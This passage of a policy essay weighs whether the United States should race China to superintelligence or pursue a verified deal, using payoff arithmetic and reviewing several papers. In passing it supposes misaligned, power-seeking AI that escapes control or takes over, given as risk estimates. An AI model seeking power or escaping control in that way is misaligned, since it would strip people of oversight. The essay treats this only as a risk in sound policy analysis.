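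The author then supposed that the United States would give up racing and try to persuade China to join the consortium. Persuasion was slightly worse than racing if it had a 10% chance of success, and better if it had a 20% chance. The author gave 20% as the threshold but tested only those two values. Based on the simulation's averages, the break-even point is about 13%.

Readers objected most strongly to the simulation's alternatives to racing. There, not racing means that the United States stops and lets China build transformative AI alone. Several readers pointed out that most advocates of a pause instead want the United States to seek an agreement, and to keep developing AI if China refuses.

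The result changes if failed talks lead back to the race. A proposal with a probability *p* of success is then worth 0.98*p* + 0.754(1 − *p*), which is more than the 0.754 from racing whenever *p* is above zero. The proposal would need a minimum chance of success only if talks could leave the United States worse off. For example, if a failed attempt used up part of the US lead and so lowered the value of the race by 0.02, the proposal would need about an 8% chance of success.

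The simulation also overestimates the consortium's value, because it includes no chance that a member cheats or the project breaks up. If 30% of consortiums collapsed into a race as good as the original, the consortium's value would fall from 0.98 to 0.91. That would still be well above the value of racing, but a country that had already lost its lead would probably face a worse race than the original.

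Another reader objected that the simulation ignores how each country's decision affects the other's. Both might prefer a slower pace and still race because neither trusts the other to slow down. The author agreed that this was missing and didn't know how to model it. The author also used lower risks than they believed in, to represent a typical reader. They later put their own estimate of doom at about 60%, mostly from races, and about 45% without a race. With those figures and the simulation's other values, racing would be worth about 0.35 and leaving transformative AI to China about 0.47.

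The post is therefore weak evidence that racing is better than a deal. It supports the narrower conclusion that the United States shouldn't simply drop out if the danger of extinction is fairly low and hardly depends on whether there is a race.

### Is racing self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing should expect a race to be disastrous. The assumptions, which they grant for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

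A well-informed rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, though they think a project of the required scale is unlikely to stay secret. Or China might stay out of a war because it thought it could still win the race, but a race that close would leave the United States no spare time for safety.

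If Chinese spies can steal American research, China can keep up, and the United States loses the lead it was racing for. But if they can't steal it, China has more reason to use force.

#### When trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is so dangerous that the race to build it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back unless it expects the other to race. Many people, by contrast, think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

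The paper's example gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the argument only works if the racer gets 2 and the other country gets 0. (The paper's table swaps these two figures, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%, and a government wouldn't need perfect verification to be that confident.

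The figure of 2 for racing alone is the disputed premise. Someone who thinks the United States would probably win safely might raise it to 9, and Washington would then need to be at least 50% confident that China was holding back before holding back itself. At 12, the United States would do better by racing even if it knew China had stopped. That is a prisoner's dilemma, which verification alone could not solve. The deal would also have to punish cheating or give Washington more for staying in it.

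| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint that would justify holding back |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for a country, even if it considers only its own interests. Grace compares the companies to chess champions playing aggressively against each other in what might not be a tournament at all. The companies may be trying hard to win something that isn't worth much, so governments can't decide whether racing is better than a deal by looking at how hard the companies are competing.

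Katzke and Futerman also show how a country that cares about survival might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. Building then looks safer. But if a deal could reduce the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back would be half as dangerous as building. Verification matters much more in this example than in the comparison of whole gambles, because the choice depends on how likely China is to build superintelligence in secret.

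Their optimism about verification also depends on their expectation that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI and have little connection to the rest of the economy until it succeeded. Inspectors could then watch the project without learning much else. This expectation has become harder to defend because, in 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to businesses and consumers, and they use the same kinds of data centre to pursue superintelligence and to serve customers. A ban on the most dangerous projects could therefore affect a large industry.

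#### Three risks

In their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of a race, Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes the United States to being overtaken, to war, and to losing control of AI. They don't assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but only the third could leave both countries under the power of something neither controlled. They call any analysis that ignores this "drastically incomplete".

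At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A larger American lead makes a Chinese win less likely, but it can increase the danger of war. A closer race puts more pressure on both countries to neglect safety. A policy that reduces one of these three risks could increase another, so an advocate of racing has to show that racing lowers the total risk.

The third risk is the hardest to estimate. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because an AI that seeks power might not succeed in taking it. They also quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The range of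 plausible risk could therefore include both levels at which the simple comparison favors racing and levels at which it favors a deal.

Rendall and colleagues worry that early success could make people complacent. If the first AGI systems behaved well, governments might assume that later ones would too, much as decades without nuclear war have led people to expect that deterrence will always work. A risk estimate based on current systems could be too low by the time a government acts on it.

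They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with other countries, so their argument against racing does not favor any particular treaty. That argument is strongest while China is not racing to superintelligence. If Beijing had already started a secret project, American restraint alone could not prevent a race, though an agreement still might.

#### What if the advantage is small?

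Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already written *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues cite for the claim that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If so, winning would be worth less than advocates of racing expect.

If superintelligence brings a decisive and lasting advantage, the dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* apply. *Against racing to AGI* covers the case where rivals can quickly copy it, so the winner gains little. There is still a case for racing between these extremes, if a lead is valuable enough to matter but too small to make China desperate, and progress is slow enough for developers to keep control.

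Katzke and Futerman accept that competition could make sense there. They say a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also say a leader might pull away gradually, but consider this less likely because rivals would see it coming and much of the new technology would spread across borders. An advocate of racing could reply that chips don't spread as easily as ideas, so a country with several times as much compute might keep its advantage for years.

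### Does a deal halve the risk?

Marsh writes that existential risks from AI or human takeover are "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B. He must mean "at most half as likely", because he has just said that Plan A is far more likely to avoid catastrophe. Read literally, his wording would be true even if a deal made the danger worse.

He doesn't derive the figure, and it's unclear whether his Plan A worlds include deals that later fail, which makes a large difference. Suppose 48% of deals fail, as in the AI Futures Project's ten-year estimate, a race carries a 30% existential risk, and every failed deal leads to a race with that same risk. Failed deals would then add 14.4 percentage points to the overall risk. For the total to stay below 15%, deals that held could have a risk of only about 1%.

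Marsh's claim is much easier to defend if even a failed deal leaves the world safer than no deal. If alignment research done during the deal halved the danger of the later race to 15%, failed deals would add only 7.2 points to the overall risk. Marsh would then be right even if deals that held had a risk of up to 15%. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether that research would still be useful after a deal broke down. A new race could also be more dangerous than the old one, because both countries would have more chips.

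Countries able to agree on Plan A would probably differ in other ways from countries that end up with Plan B. Their leaders might understand AI better and trust each other more, which would reduce the danger even without a treaty. Comparing the risk under the two plans would then overstate how much a deal could achieve. Someone deciding whether to put political effort into a deal needs to know how much it would reduce the risk given the governments that actually exist.

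If Marsh's ratio were right, Greenblatt's estimate of a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A would imply at least 14% under Plan B. But Marsh's claim also covers people using AI to seize power, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

A deal could have a larger effect than Marsh's figure suggests, because he expects a company-led race under Plan C or D rather than Plan B. He thinks that without government oversight, at least one company would very probably rush to misaligned superintelligence, while the danger of Chinese escalation might be no smaller. But a president can also replace Plan C or D with Plan B, so some of the improvement wouldn't require China's agreement.

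### What if nobody wins?

The four exits leave out a future in which the United States and China compete for decades and neither wins. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. He thinks asymmetric bipolarity is more likely, with each country leading in a different part of the field. American companies would sell the most advanced AI services. Chinese companies would spread cheaper, slightly less advanced technology around the world and apply AI to machines, factories and infrastructure.

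According to both Gwern and a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, China could probably build a superintelligence soon after the United States did. The United States might then lose its monopoly, unless its lead had immediately given it a decisive advantage.

The threat of mutual sabotage could also stop either country from winning. Unlike Kahl's future, this would require both governments to fear superintelligence and watch for it constantly.

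Marsh's argument that every exit from the race is bad is much weaker if the two countries don't need an exit. Open-ended competition is not itself an exit, as Marsh could point out, because the race continues, but the race would no longer force anyone towards one of his four endings.

Competition without a winner is most plausible if AI improves gradually and new methods spread quickly. An intelligence explosion would make it much less likely. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but Chinese models are still within a year of American ones. Such a competition could also last ten years and then end suddenly when one country automates the rest of its research.

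A deal between Washington and Beijing to limit training runs would not remove the other dangers, and it would do little about many of them. Companies could still build misaligned AI, and two evenly matched countries could still fight over Taiwan. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that even without superintelligence, ordinary market competition could produce very bad results by gradually taking power away from people or concentrating it in a few hands.

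#### Paying for insurance

If no intelligence explosion or decisive advantage was coming, a deal would have protected against a danger that never arrived. Like insurance, it could still have been worthwhile, depending on how likely the danger had seemed and how much the two countries had given up.

In the example, a reliable deal is worth about 22 points more than the dangerous race. Suppose the deal would be *m* points worse than no deal if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. If *q* is the chance of the dangerous race, the deal is worth signing when 22*q* > *m*(1 − *q*). This means *q* must be above about 8% if the deal would be 2 points worse in the ordinary case, and above about 31% if it would be 10 points worse.

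The drawbacks of a deal depend on its terms. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is little compared with what companies spend on AI, but it excludes losses from inspections that could reveal trade secrets and limits that could delay products. Another Astral Codex Ten reader objected that slowing AI would delay useful inventions and weaken the best available solution to problems such as falling productivity.

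*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo thinks the delay would be bearable because the economy could still double every year during a slowdown. This is true only if AI is extraordinarily powerful. If progress is gradual, growth would be far lower, but a limit on capability might do little harm because companies would take years to reach it. A limit on the number of chips or the size of training runs could do much more harm, since it would restrict ordinary AI whether or not the models were dangerous.

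One Astral Codex Ten reader wanted more in Plan A on what should happen if self-improving AI stalled. Negotiators could give the strictest limits an expiry date, so that the limits would lapse unless both governments renewed them. They could also have those limits take effect only when specific warning signs appeared, such as AI doing most of the research at a leading company. But a government that wanted to avoid the limits would then have a reason to hide the warning signs, and monitoring would have to start before the limits did.

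The narrow transparency deal that Marsh suggests as a first step would require even smaller sacrifices. Washington and Beijing would have spent some money and given up some secrets if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. If AI proved transformative, they would already have inspectors in place when they began to negotiate limits.
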